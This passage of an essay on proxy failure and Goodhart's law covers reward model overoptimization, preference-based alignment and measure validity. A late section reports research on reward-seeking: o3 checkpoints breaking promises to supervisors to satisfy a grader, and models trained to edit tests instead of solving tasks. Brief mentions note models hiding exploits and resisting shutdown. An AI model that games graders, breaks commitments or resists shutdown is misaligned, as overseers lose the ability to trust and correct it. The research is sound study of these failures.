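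Next, suppose that the goal has a ceiling, with G uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that the error follows an exponential distribution, which has a heavier tail than the normal. As selection gets stricter, the average G of the chosen candidates rises and then levels off, after which further selection neither helps nor harms. If the errors are small, the average levels off near the ceiling.

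With the same ceiling and a power-law error, whose tail is heavy like that of wealth, the average G rises at first as the threshold on M goes up, then falls back to the average of candidates picked at random. An enormous M is almost certainly the product of an enormous error, so it is almost no guide to G. While the average is falling, the candidates with the highest M are worse than those just below them. A poor candidate needs a larger error to reach the threshold, and with a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the actual error tends to exceed it.

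El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when a measure's errors have thick tails. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, selecting much less than the top half of candidates can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Few measures of anything people care about come close to that, so it matters a great deal whether the errors really have a thick tail. If the goal's own tail is thicker than the error's, for example, the measure remains an excellent guide even at the extremes.

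Even with a power-law error, selection in this example ends no worse than a random choice. Selection can do worse than that if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of G, but has a thicker tail where G is lower. The candidates with the highest scores then tend to be very bad, and as selection gets stricter, the average G of those selected falls without limit.

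El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system has already shown. The measure of the user's satisfaction accurately reflects the user's original tastes but underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, they found a correlation of 0.8 between measured and true satisfaction, the same as between the district's test and the specialists' grades. Yet the version with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best version had a true score of 56,539. They don't regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a measure can have a correlation of 0.8 with the goal and still give its highest score to a version that does badly.

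Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, look more closely at errors that depend on the goal. If the error and the goal are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the dependence makes little difference, and the goal keeps rising as people select harder. With the district's figures and no dependence, their formula also gives 0.64. If the error is instead heavy-tailed and its largest values tend to occur where the goal is smallest, selection drives the goal down to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. So it is a good rule that heavier tails are worse only when the error and the goal are independent.

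### Reward models

The best-known measurements of this effect come from language models. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a program, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly on the reward model, a proxy for people's judgement.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far developers can maximise a proxy's score before the answers get worse. Having people judge enough answers would have been very expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies. They could then maximise a proxy's score and check the gold score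 at every stage.

They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the experimenters keep the one that the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, they change the language model itself. To measure how far the optimised model had moved from the original, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β for constants that depend on the proxy, the gold score R closely followed these curves:

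- For best-of-n sampling, R = d(α − βd).
- For reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d).

In both cases the gold score rises and then falls. With best-of-n sampling it peaks at a distance of d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for this curve after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

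Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal failure, because regressional error with bell-shaped noise could have slowed the score's rise but not reversed it. In their example, a reward model learns from its training data that longer answers are better, and a language model trained against it keeps writing longer answers after length has stopped helping. Larger proxies and more labelled data both reduced the problem, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but in these experiments it had the same effect as stopping training earlier.

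These were GPT-3 models, and Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial failure because the models were too weak to manipulate a proxy. They warned that the curves might no longer hold once models were able to do so. The warning was justified, since Neth cites later work in which language models exploited flaws in coding and problem-solving tasks and hid that they had done so.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the basic problem persists in methods that train directly on people's preferences and in methods that only select among finished answers. True reward doesn't always rise and then fall, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is always wrong by the same amount. If every answer gets ten points too many, the ranking is still correct, and choosing the highest score does no harm. The paper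 also describes work by Khalaf and colleagues, who identify conditions under which true reward only rises, rises and then falls, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that penalising a language model for moving away from the original model gives no protection if the reward model's errors have heavy tails. The language model could behave normally almost all the time and occasionally produce an answer that the reward model wildly overrates. Its average reward would be huge and its distance from the original tiny, yet its answers would be no more useful than before. The penalty works if the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in the two open reward models they tested, but they doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

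Gao and colleagues did not find a neat formula for the effect of the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons (not a measure, here) and K is the limit on the KL divergence. They tested how the gain depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted very well.

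Extra data therefore help little. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 40 per cent. Similarly, the tallest of a million people isn't much taller than the tallest of a thousand. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow only as fast as log M. A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks optimising the proxy's mistakes.

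In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective defined by outcomes will end in catastrophe. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and an agent whose ability is limited to the right degree does a lot of good. They illustrate this with an AI agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it does nothing, the grid runs as before, and if it acts at random, it probably can't get a change accepted. It would need skill to do serious damage. The district's table shows the same pattern on a small scale, because a district not capable enough to get past the second row would have done very well.

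### Obeying the axioms

Neth considers three ways to avoid proxy failure. One is to do without a proxy by relying on decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. Decision theorists have proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, they are in effect maximising some utility function, even if nobody can write it down. One axiom, transitivity, requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. So perhaps the board should just make sure its preferences are consistent.

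Satisfying the axioms doesn't help, because they don't restrict the utility function. A board that always prefers the higher test score has transitive preferences, since numbers are ordered, but it will still drive y to zero. Neth makes the same point about an AI system, which could satisfy every axiom and still kill everyone. The system could also be made to learn what people prefer, but Neth thinks that is no easier than constructing a good proxy.

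### Changing the proxy

The district could also aim at x for a while and then at something else. To choose the next target, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare the sensitivity of each feature, which they define as the true utility gained from a small increase in the feature divided by the resources that increase requires. At (4, 2), y is four times as sensitive as x, because a small increase in y adds as much utility as the same increase in x but takes a quarter of the resources. The district should therefore move resources from x to y until the two sensitivities are equal, which happens at (3.32, 3.32). They prove that, with more features, the world will approach the best state if people keep revising the proxy to consist of the most and least sensitive features and hold all the others constant.

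They also consider keeping one proxy and forbidding any change to the features it omits. This works well in the district's case, where maximising x with y fixed at 3 ends at the second row of the table, worth 6.58. But someone has to check whether y has changed, and in practice there may be many omitted features that nobody has listed.

Neth objects that changing the proxy requires people to measure every feature and to know how much true utility depends on each. People use proxies because they can't do this. The objection seems slightly too strong. The reading district can't afford to have specialists assess every pupil, but it could afford to have them assess 200, which might be enough to discover that y had become the better investment. Neth is right, however, that the district could never learn this from the test scores alone.

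### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's most modest suggestion is to maximise the best available proxy, stop when true value starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse, not how good they are. The method avoids a long decline, but it won't always find the best state, and it may fail to improve on the starting point because true value sometimes falls at once.

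The proxy doesn't show when to stop, because x rises in every row of the table. Two districts could start at (3, 3) and get identical test results every year, yet have different goals. In one, true utility is x + y, as before. In the other, people have concluded after careful thought that only the tested skills matter, so true utility is x. The first district should stop at 3.58 and the second should continue to 4.25. A rule based only on test scores would stop both at the same point, so it would be wrong for at least one of them. Both boards need to know what they value, and the first also needs to know what is happening to y.

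Gao and colleagues could locate the peak because they had the gold scores. A developer with only the proxy's scores would have seen them keep rising. In the English hospital that delayed its eye patients' follow-up appointments, the waiting-time figures did not show the harm, so someone had to examine the patients to find it.

Calculating the limit proposed by Aouad and colleagues requires access to the target, even though a developer can do it before optimising anything. The calculation uses the number of comparisons, and each comparison is a small piece of evidence about the target. Applying the rules about tails and correlations also requires access to the target. To find out whether the errors have a heavy tail, someone has to compare the measure with the goal in at least some cases.

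Even with such access, it can be hard to know when to stop. The damage may appear years later, for example if children trained on short passages become adults who never read. True value may also fall for an unrelated reason, such as a flu epidemic in the month of the test, and a district would be wrong to abandon its reading lessons because of that. Stopping an AI system is harder still, because the system must allow people to switch it off. Neth cites some evidence that language models resist this, though it is unclear how much of that is role-play.

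Researchers usually check a language model's proxy by asking people which answers they prefer. Gao and colleagues skipped this step by treating the gold model's labels as the truth, which they name as the main limitation of their work. People sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. In an earlier experiment, researchers used human feedback to train a robotic hand to grasp a ball, and the hand learned to look as though it was grasping the ball.

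## Treating records of human choice as the standard of what is good

The people who trained the robotic hand preferred the attempts in which it only seemed to be holding the ball, so the record of their choices was accurate. Those choices were clearly mistaken, since anyone can check whether a hand is holding a ball. It is harder to call a choice wrong when it is between two jobs, or between two answers to a moral question, which makes it tempting to treat the choice itself as the standard. If what is good for people is simply what they choose, a record of their choices measures the good directly rather than by proxy.

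Economists were arguing about this long before anyone trained an AI system on human choices.

### Getting what you prefer and being better off

Suppose a town has a spare plot with room for either a swimming pool or a car park. An economist doing a cost-benefit analysis estimates how much each resident would pay for either one, partly from what people have paid for similar things, and adds up the amounts. If the pool has the larger total after subtracting costs, the economist reports that it would do more for the town's welfare. The economist has first inferred what people prefer from what they choose, and then inferred what makes them better off from what they prefer.

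Philosophers defend the inference from preference to welfare in two ways. The constitutive view is that being well off is getting what you prefer, while the evidential view is that preferences are a sign of welfare, whatever welfare is. Hausman takes the evidential view in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, having worked it out earlier with Michael McPherson. They think preferences are a reliable guide to welfare when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them.

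Residents can fail either condition. Doreen wants the pool because she falsely believes that swimming will cure her deafness. Tom wants the pool because the local children have nowhere to go, even though it would be right outside his window and he hates the noise. On the evidential view, the economist should discount both preferences as evidence about Doreen's and Tom's own welfare. On the simplest constitutive view, the pool makes them both better off, because both get what they prefer.

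It is a little unfair to say that the constitutive view mistakes a measure for the good, because it is a theory of what welfare is. Combined with the premise that the town ought to promote welfare, it gives a valid argument from preferences to pools. Both premises are explicit, so a critic can attack either. The theory doesn't depend on preferences being easy to measure, but someone who adopts it for that reason does confuse the measure with the good. Economists have plenty of data on what people buy and much less on how well their lives go, but that is a bad reason to conclude that welfare is what people buy.

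People who hold the evidential view can make the mistake too. Suppose a parking company's campaign persuades residents who don't drive to want a car park. If the town builds it because preferences are good evidence of welfare, it repeats the father's error with the thermometer, since the campaign changed what the residents wanted without changing how much a car park would benefit them.

Defenders of the constitutive view usually answer cases like Doreen's by appealing to the preferences people would have if they were well informed, rather than the ones they actually have. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* gives this answer. A well-informed Doreen wouldn't expect the pool to help her hearing, so building it doesn't make her better off. This seems right about Doreen, but economists have records only of what people actually choose, and on this view those choices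 are a proxy for informed preferences. Both sides should therefore treat choice data as evidence, even though they disagree about what welfare is.

Tom's case is harder for them, since he already knows all the facts. A defender could count only his preferences about his own life, but would then need a way to identify them that doesn't already rely on an idea of what is good for him.

The evidential view is also incomplete. Sarch (2015) argues that its defenders still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence, or at least the best available. People normally check a thermometer against another thermometer, but Hausman and McPherson wanted a defence that didn't depend on any theory of well-being, which makes it hard to say what to check preferences against. Even so, people who disagree about theories can agree that chronic pain is bad for someone. That would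 be enough to catch gross errors, though probably not to decide between a pool and a car park.

### Choices as training data

Research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, relies heavily on human choices. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on the subject, starting from four influential ones and collecting others, from 2016 to 2024, that cited them. By their count, 82 per cent of the papers used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9 per cent based values on principles. Ninety per cent treated values as measurable, but 79 per cent neither defined nor described "values". These figures are rough, since two readers judging whether the same paper defined values agreed only about three-quarters of the time.

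Using preferences as a stand-in for values is not a mistake if researchers know they are doing it. One of the four starting papers acknowledged that its method fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the company's labellers and researchers, rather than to human values in any broader sense. But four papers in five don't define values, so their readers can't judge how far the preferences might differ from them.

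*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the dominant approach to alignment "preferentist" and says it assumes that preferences represent human values adequately, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that AI systems should align with the preferences of one or more people. The paper rejects this approach and proposes that an AI system should instead meet standards appropriate to its social role, which everyone with a stake would negotiate. For example, an assistant that helps with tax returns might follow standards for honest bookkeeping even when its user would prefer to leave out some income.

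### Can a framework fill the gap?

Spizzirri thinks that choosing a better proxy would not solve the problem. Suppose someone comparing two chatbot answers clicks on the first. According to Spizzirri, the click might express a deep ethical commitment, a passing whim, a wish to fit in, a misunderstanding of the options, or an attempt to influence how the system behaves in future. The record is the same in every case. He argues that no further data about behaviour could resolve the ambiguity, because it is between what someone chose and what they ought to choose.

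This seems half right. More data could often separate the five explanations. A researcher could ask again next week, which would expose many of the whims, or explain the second answer and see whether the person switches. Eventually the researcher might be confident that the person clicked out of deep commitment. But people can be deeply committed to terrible causes, and asking again won't show whether this is one of them. Only the question of whether the cause is good needs a normative premise. The others are factual questions about the person, even if they are hard to answer.

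Designers can object that they never meant to get values from data alone, since they assume a normative framework and use the data to fill in the details. In an assistance game, for instance, they assume that the person being helped has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and the AI system estimates those numbers from what the person does. Spizzirri replies that this moves the is–ought gap without bridging it. He argues that assuming human values take this form is a normative commitment disguised as a modelling choice. He also thinks the assumption is false, citing the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure.

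Relocating the is–ought gap is not a failure in itself, because every good argument for an ought has a bridge premise. The argument should be judged by whether the designer has stated that premise and whether it is true. For an assistance game, the premise is roughly that the system ought to bring about whatever ranks highest on this person's utility function. Once this is written down, it is easy to object that the person might be cruel or that someone else might be made worse off. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that the usual definition of alignment leaves open whose values are the proper target.

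Berlin's objection belongs on the same list. If he is right, no single scale can represent everything that matters to a person, and the premise is false or at best a simplification. A designer might reply that the system could keep several scales and never combine them. Spizzirri answers that to pick an action, the system must still weigh the values against each other, choose arbitrarily or ask a human every time. That is a real difficulty, but philosophers dispute pluralism about values, and Spizzirri is too quick to treat Berlin as having settled the matter.

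His complaint about disguise is the stronger one. Smart and colleagues found that 87 per cent of the papers they reviewed used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly, as part of the technical method. A reader who finds it among the equations may not notice that it involves a judgement about what ought to happen.

Spizzirri also considers two possible philosophical solutions. Moral realists believe that there are objective moral facts, so enough data about human behaviour might track them. He grants that this would turn alignment into a problem of estimation, but objects that realists disagree radically about what the facts are. He also points out, correctly, that nobody knows how to tell whether a system has tracked the facts or only a biased sample of behaviour. Constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard hold that moral truths are the products of a rational procedure, which suggests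 building the procedure into the machine. But constructivists disagree about the procedure, and he is right that data about behaviour can't show which of their proposals is correct.

### Wanting a comic, or wanting a novel and choosing badly

Even if a system should give people what they want, it still has to find out what that is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that it can't do so from behaviour alone.

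A boy called Ben, for example, visits the school library every week and always borrows a comic, never a novel. At least three explanations fit his record perfectly.

| What Ben wants | How he chooses | What he borrows |
|---|---|---|
| A comic | He picks what he wants most | A comic |
| A novel | He picks what he wants least | A comic |
| Neither in particular | He takes a comic whatever he wants | A comic |

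Armstrong and Mindermann split each explanation into a reward function R, which gives each option a number, and a planner p, which turns those numbers into behaviour. If Ben wants a comic, R might give the comic 1 and the novel 0, and p picks the option with the highest number. If both are reversed, −R gives the comic −1 and the novel 0, and −p picks the option with the lowest number, which is again the comic. The two minus signs cancel, so (p, R) and (−p, −R) always predict the same behaviour, for any person. If Ben's planner produces the same behaviour whatever he wants, any reward function will fit.

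Watching Ben for longer wouldn't help, because the proof assumes an observer who already knows what Ben would do in every situation. That presumably includes what he would say if a librarian asked him, since speaking is a behavior.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. The paper's main result is that this rule doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Two minus signs add almost nothing to that length, so the explanation that Ben wants novels and chooses perversely is about as simple as the explanation that he wants comics and chooses well. The explanation that he takes a comic regardless of what he wants is close to the simplest of all, because any explanation has to contain enough information to predict his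 behaviour, and this one contains hardly anything else.

For real people, the true explanation is probably a good deal longer, because it has to describe how they fall short of getting what they want. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper's wants and failings would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is longer, but they don't prove it. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one the true explanation could be the shortest.

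A library system that picked the wrong explanation would hide the comics from a boy who loves them. In general, a system that knows nothing about how people plan can't avoid serious error by being cautious. Whatever it does, there is some set of wants that fits the record and under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this an instance of Hume's is–ought problem. It does involve a norm, because anyone who says that Ben chose badly is judging him by some standard of good choosing. Otherwise it looks more like a problem about other minds, since what Ben wants is a fact about Ben, and a librarian who knew it would still need a further premise to conclude that the library ought to buy more comics. People judge one another's choices all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they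 share assumptions that didn't come from observation alone. They hope that researchers can find a small set of these "normative assumptions" to build into AI systems, and a good first one would be that people don't usually pick what they want least.

The theorem also covers only behaviour. A neuroscientist who could trace how Ben decides might learn more, but would still need a reason to call one part of the process his wants and another his planning.

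### Means and ends on a mountain

Even when people choose sensibly, they choose some things for their own sake and others for what they lead to. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice take vegetables instead of ice cream. If she likes the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. An assistant that assumes she chooses everything for its own sake could keep serving her vegetables she dislikes.

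Even slightly mixing means with ends can give the worst possible result, as a constructed example shows. The version below uses a mountain and round numbers.

A robot can be in one of three places. It earns 0 for a day at base camp, −1 for a day on the slope, which is cold and miserable, and 100 for a day at the summit. Each day at base camp, there is a 1 in 98 chance that the weather lets it set off, so it waits 98 days on average. It then spends a day on the slope and a day at the summit before returning to base camp. It can also stay on the slope indefinitely.

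The best plan is to keep going for the summit. Each round takes 100 days on average and earns 99, or 0.99 a day. The worst plan is to go up to the slope and stay there.

Now suppose the robot learns its rewards from people. They approve of the slope because it leads to the summit, so the learned reward for a day on the slope is 5 instead of −1. The other two learned rewards are correct.

| Plan | True reward per day | Learned reward per day |
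|---|---|---|
| Keep going for the summit | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Stay on the slope | −1 | 5 |

A robot that maximises the learned reward will stay on the slope for ever. It would do the same with any learned reward for the slope above about 1.01, roughly a hundredth of the reward for the summit.

Marklund and colleagues make "slight" precise by treating the learned reward as a mixture, (1 − β)r + βV, up to a change of scale. The true reward for being in a given place is r, and V is the value of being there, which includes all the reward a good climber can expect afterwards. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, however small, the worst plan will look best if the prize is large enough and the wait for it is long enough.

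A common way of training AI systems can produce far more than a slight mixture. People compare two short clips of behaviour, and the program is built on the assumption that they pick the clip with more reward. But people also care about where a clip ends. A climber at base camp would much rather be on the slope, because the summit is then a day away. In the example, V is about 97 higher on the slope than at base camp, and about 99 higher at the summit, so the slope looks nearly as good as the summit. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose in this way between single-step clips, the program will learn V instead of r, given unlimited data. Longer clips give a blend of the two. More comparisons would therefore improve the program's predictions of what people choose without correcting its errors about what they want for its own sake.

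The disaster depends on the robot rarely being able to reach the good place on the mountain, and being able to stay indefinitely in the unpleasant place on the way there. Without these conditions, treating a means as an end may do little harm. The definition of a mixture is also probably too neat for real training data, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. But something similar has happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on learned rewards climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

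Their most worrying case is hypothetical. Therapists treat obsessive compulsive disorder partly by asking a patient to resist a compulsion, such as handwashing, for a minute and then for gradually longer periods. An AI therapist that learned its rewards from human therapists' sessions might come to value the short abstentions themselves. Since a cured patient stops coming, it could get more reward by repeatedly asking for one minute. A well-meaning company would notice and fix this, but might then find the system pursuing some other intermediate step.

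### Giving the machine values instead

The philosopher Ruth Chang wants designers to stop relying on proxies like these. In *Aligning AI with Human Values*, a workshop draft, Chang (2025) traces much of the trouble to the assumption that a machine can, across a wide range of circumstances, achieve an evaluative goal by pursuing a non-evaluative one instead. King Midas, for example, wanted love, health and a peaceful kingdom, but asked for gold. Amazon wanted the best recruits, but built a system that looked for people like those it had already hired, who were mostly men. The system marked down applicants who had captained a women's chess club. Another program used predicted medical spending to find the sickest patients in America. It missed more than half of the Black patients it should have found, because Black patients tended to get the same care as white patients only when they were much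 sicker.

Chang also thinks preferences are the wrong standard. In Chang's example, Adam is a narcissist who always puts himself first, and correcting his logic and his factual mistakes might not change that. A person's preferences are sure to reflect human values only if the person already responds to those values, and then the values are the real standard. This is a good objection to using even informed preferences as the standard for how an AI system should treat everyone. It is a weaker objection to the constitutive view of welfare, which is only about what is good for Adam.

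Chang proposes instead that people give machines evaluative information through considered judgements. A hiring committee would first decide which values make someone the best hire, perhaps productivity, creativity in a team and loyalty, and the machine would compare the candidates on those. Designers would build separate algorithms for kinds of choice in which different things matter.

The machine would also have to recognise hard choices. Suppose Arun is very productive but poor at solving problems, while Bing is less productive but creative and a terrific colleague. Neither seems better, but they don't seem equal either, because making Arun slightly more productive wouldn't make him the better candidate. Chang describes such candidates as "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. The machine should hand such cases to the committee. The members might commit themselves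 to productivity, and the machine would then give it more weight in future. Or they might choose Arun without thinking him the better candidate, which Chang calls drifting.

This should worry anyone who trains a system on choices, even if they reject the rest of the proposal. The personnel file records "Arun over Bing" whether the committee committed to Arun or drifted. A system trained on the file will rate Arun as better, even though a committee that drifted never believed that.

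Chang's machine may still rely on proxies. When a manager judges that Bing is loyal and types this in, the machine has only a record of that judgement, which may be wrong. Spizzirri raises a similar problem for Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write principles in plain language and a model revises its own answers to comply with them. The principles are normative, but the model learns from examples of which revisions count as complying. A record of considered judgements still needs to be checked, though it is probably a much better guide to who would make a good colleague than a record of past hires, because somebody has at least considered that question.

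### What the grader wants

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning against a grader, an automated process that scores the model's work. A model might learn to do the work as its developers intend, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, so nobody can tell from behavior alone which kind they have trained.

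Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate them by changing what a model believes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the method briefly, and a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the details. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader rewards would be simpler, but it works only sometimes, because capable models often suspect that such a statement is a test and then act as they think the tester would like. It did work in one test, where a user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

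So the researchers instilled the belief by generating fake memos, news articles and textbooks, about 4,600 for each belief, and training two copies of the same model on them. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain style of code and users who prefer the opposite style. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers then measured the difference in how often the copies used the style. If the first copy uses it 90 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 60 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap.

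The documents had to include both sides' preferences, because in early trials with only one side's, models tended to infer that whoever they were trying to please shared the preference they had read about. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither was the right answer. The researchers made the grader's preference conflict with what users or OpenAI's leadership preferred and, as a control, with a fictional European law.

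To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame that model's training, which is plausible because the model they started from already favoured the grader.

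They then tested four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the law.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, and the other set reversed the two preferences. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the model broke its promise.

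| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before reading any documents, the late version already broke its promise close to 87 per cent of the time, so the documents about a grader that rewards finishing didn't make it dishonest. It stopped breaking its promises when it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

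Training a model to cheat also increased the gap. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. On one of the coding styles, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

These results have several limits. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short coding tasks, and the increase was weaker on some of those tasks than on others. Training on fake documents may change more than the intended belief. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the documents substantially before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model might only mean that the documents didn't change its beliefs. The results also rely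 on an assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because a model that wanted to annoy the grader and always chose badly would produce the same table. Nobody takes that possibility seriously, but the data alone don't rule it out.

The experiments don't show that the late version of o3 mistook the grader's verdict for what is good, because a model counts as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or for some other purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself. In one run, the model recalled that the leadership counted any broken promise as a failure, reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, and broke its promise. That looks more like knowingly gaming a measure than confusing it with what is good. A developer could easily make that mistake, though. When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91 per cent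 of the time, and anyone who saw only that record would have thought it fairly honest.

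## Defining the target separately and testing the measure against it

A developer who wants an honest model could decide what honesty requires before looking at how often the model keeps its promises. The 91 per cent would then be evidence to check against that standard. Many critics of metrics recommend this order of work for people as well as machines. Spelled out, it has five steps, which the reading district could follow like this:

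1. State the value sought and who decides it. The elected board consults parents and teachers, and resolves that every child should leave school able and willing to read what adult life requires.
2. Define the construct. With help from specialists, the board settles that "able to read" means understanding an unfamiliar page of ordinary prose well enough to act on it.
3. Choose a measure. The 40-question test is affordable and covers part of this.
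4. Gather evidence that the measure tracks the construct. Specialists listen to 200 children read and compare their judgements with the scores.
5. Justify separately any use of the measure as a target. If the superintendent wants schools to aim for 70, someone has to show that what schools do to get there will improve reading, and that the improvement is worth what it displaces.

The board can always revise an earlier decision. But if it begins with the test it already owns, it will tend to define reading as whatever the test covers. Nobody will then think of listening to the 200 children, because there will seem to be nothing to compare the scores with.

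### Weber and the psychologists

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the best-known argument for separating values from measurement. In a 1904 essay on objectivity in social science, he held that an empirical science can show people what they can do and sometimes what they really want, but not what they should do. A scientist can tell a minister whether a policy would achieve its aim, what side effects it would have, and whether the aim conflicts with the minister's other aims, but the minister must decide whether the aim is worth those side effects and conflicts. Weber accepted that scientists need values to decide what is worth studying, but he wanted them to stop presenting their values as findings.

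Weber said less about how to check a measure. Cronbach and Meehl addressed that problem for psychological traits, which have no agreed standard to compare a test with. They proposed predicting what should be true if the test measures the trait, then checking whether those predictions hold. If the spring test measures reading, children who score well should cope with an unfamiliar bus timetable, good teaching should raise the scores, and a child's score shouldn't depend much on whether the passage is about football.

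Jacobs and Wallach brought such checks to algorithms. They point out that computer scientists mostly test how well a system predicts new cases of the outcome it learned from, which does not show that the outcome was the right one. Even a simple check, such as whether a measure gives a similar answer twice, can reveal a problem. A model that infers teachers' effectiveness from their pupils' test scores gave Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. He is very unlikely to have improved that much.

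Jacobs and Wallach also follow the psychologist Samuel Messick in counting the consequences of using a measure as part of its validity. "Validity" then covers both the evidence about the measure and the case for using it, and Cizek and Shepard disagree about whether it should. Whatever the two are called, someone has to provide both. In one of Jacobs and Wallach's examples, a designer sets the height of a kitchen counter by the owner's standing height. The measurement may be perfect, but it is the wrong one to use if the owner is in a wheelchair.

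In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) describe a study that searched medical records for signs of a future stroke. Some of the strongest predictors, including accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, made no sense as causes. The records showed who had seen a doctor, had the right tests and received a billing code for stroke, rather than who had actually had a stroke, so the model had largely learned to pick out people who use a lot of health care.

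### A score for sick patients

A similar mistake affected far more people. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because places are expensive, the health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose who gets them. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used algorithms, which Chang also gives as an example of a bad proxy. The study used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

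The algorithm turned a year of insurance claims into a risk score. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted the next year's medical costs. It predicted costs well for both Black and white patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average that next year and white patients $34,059.

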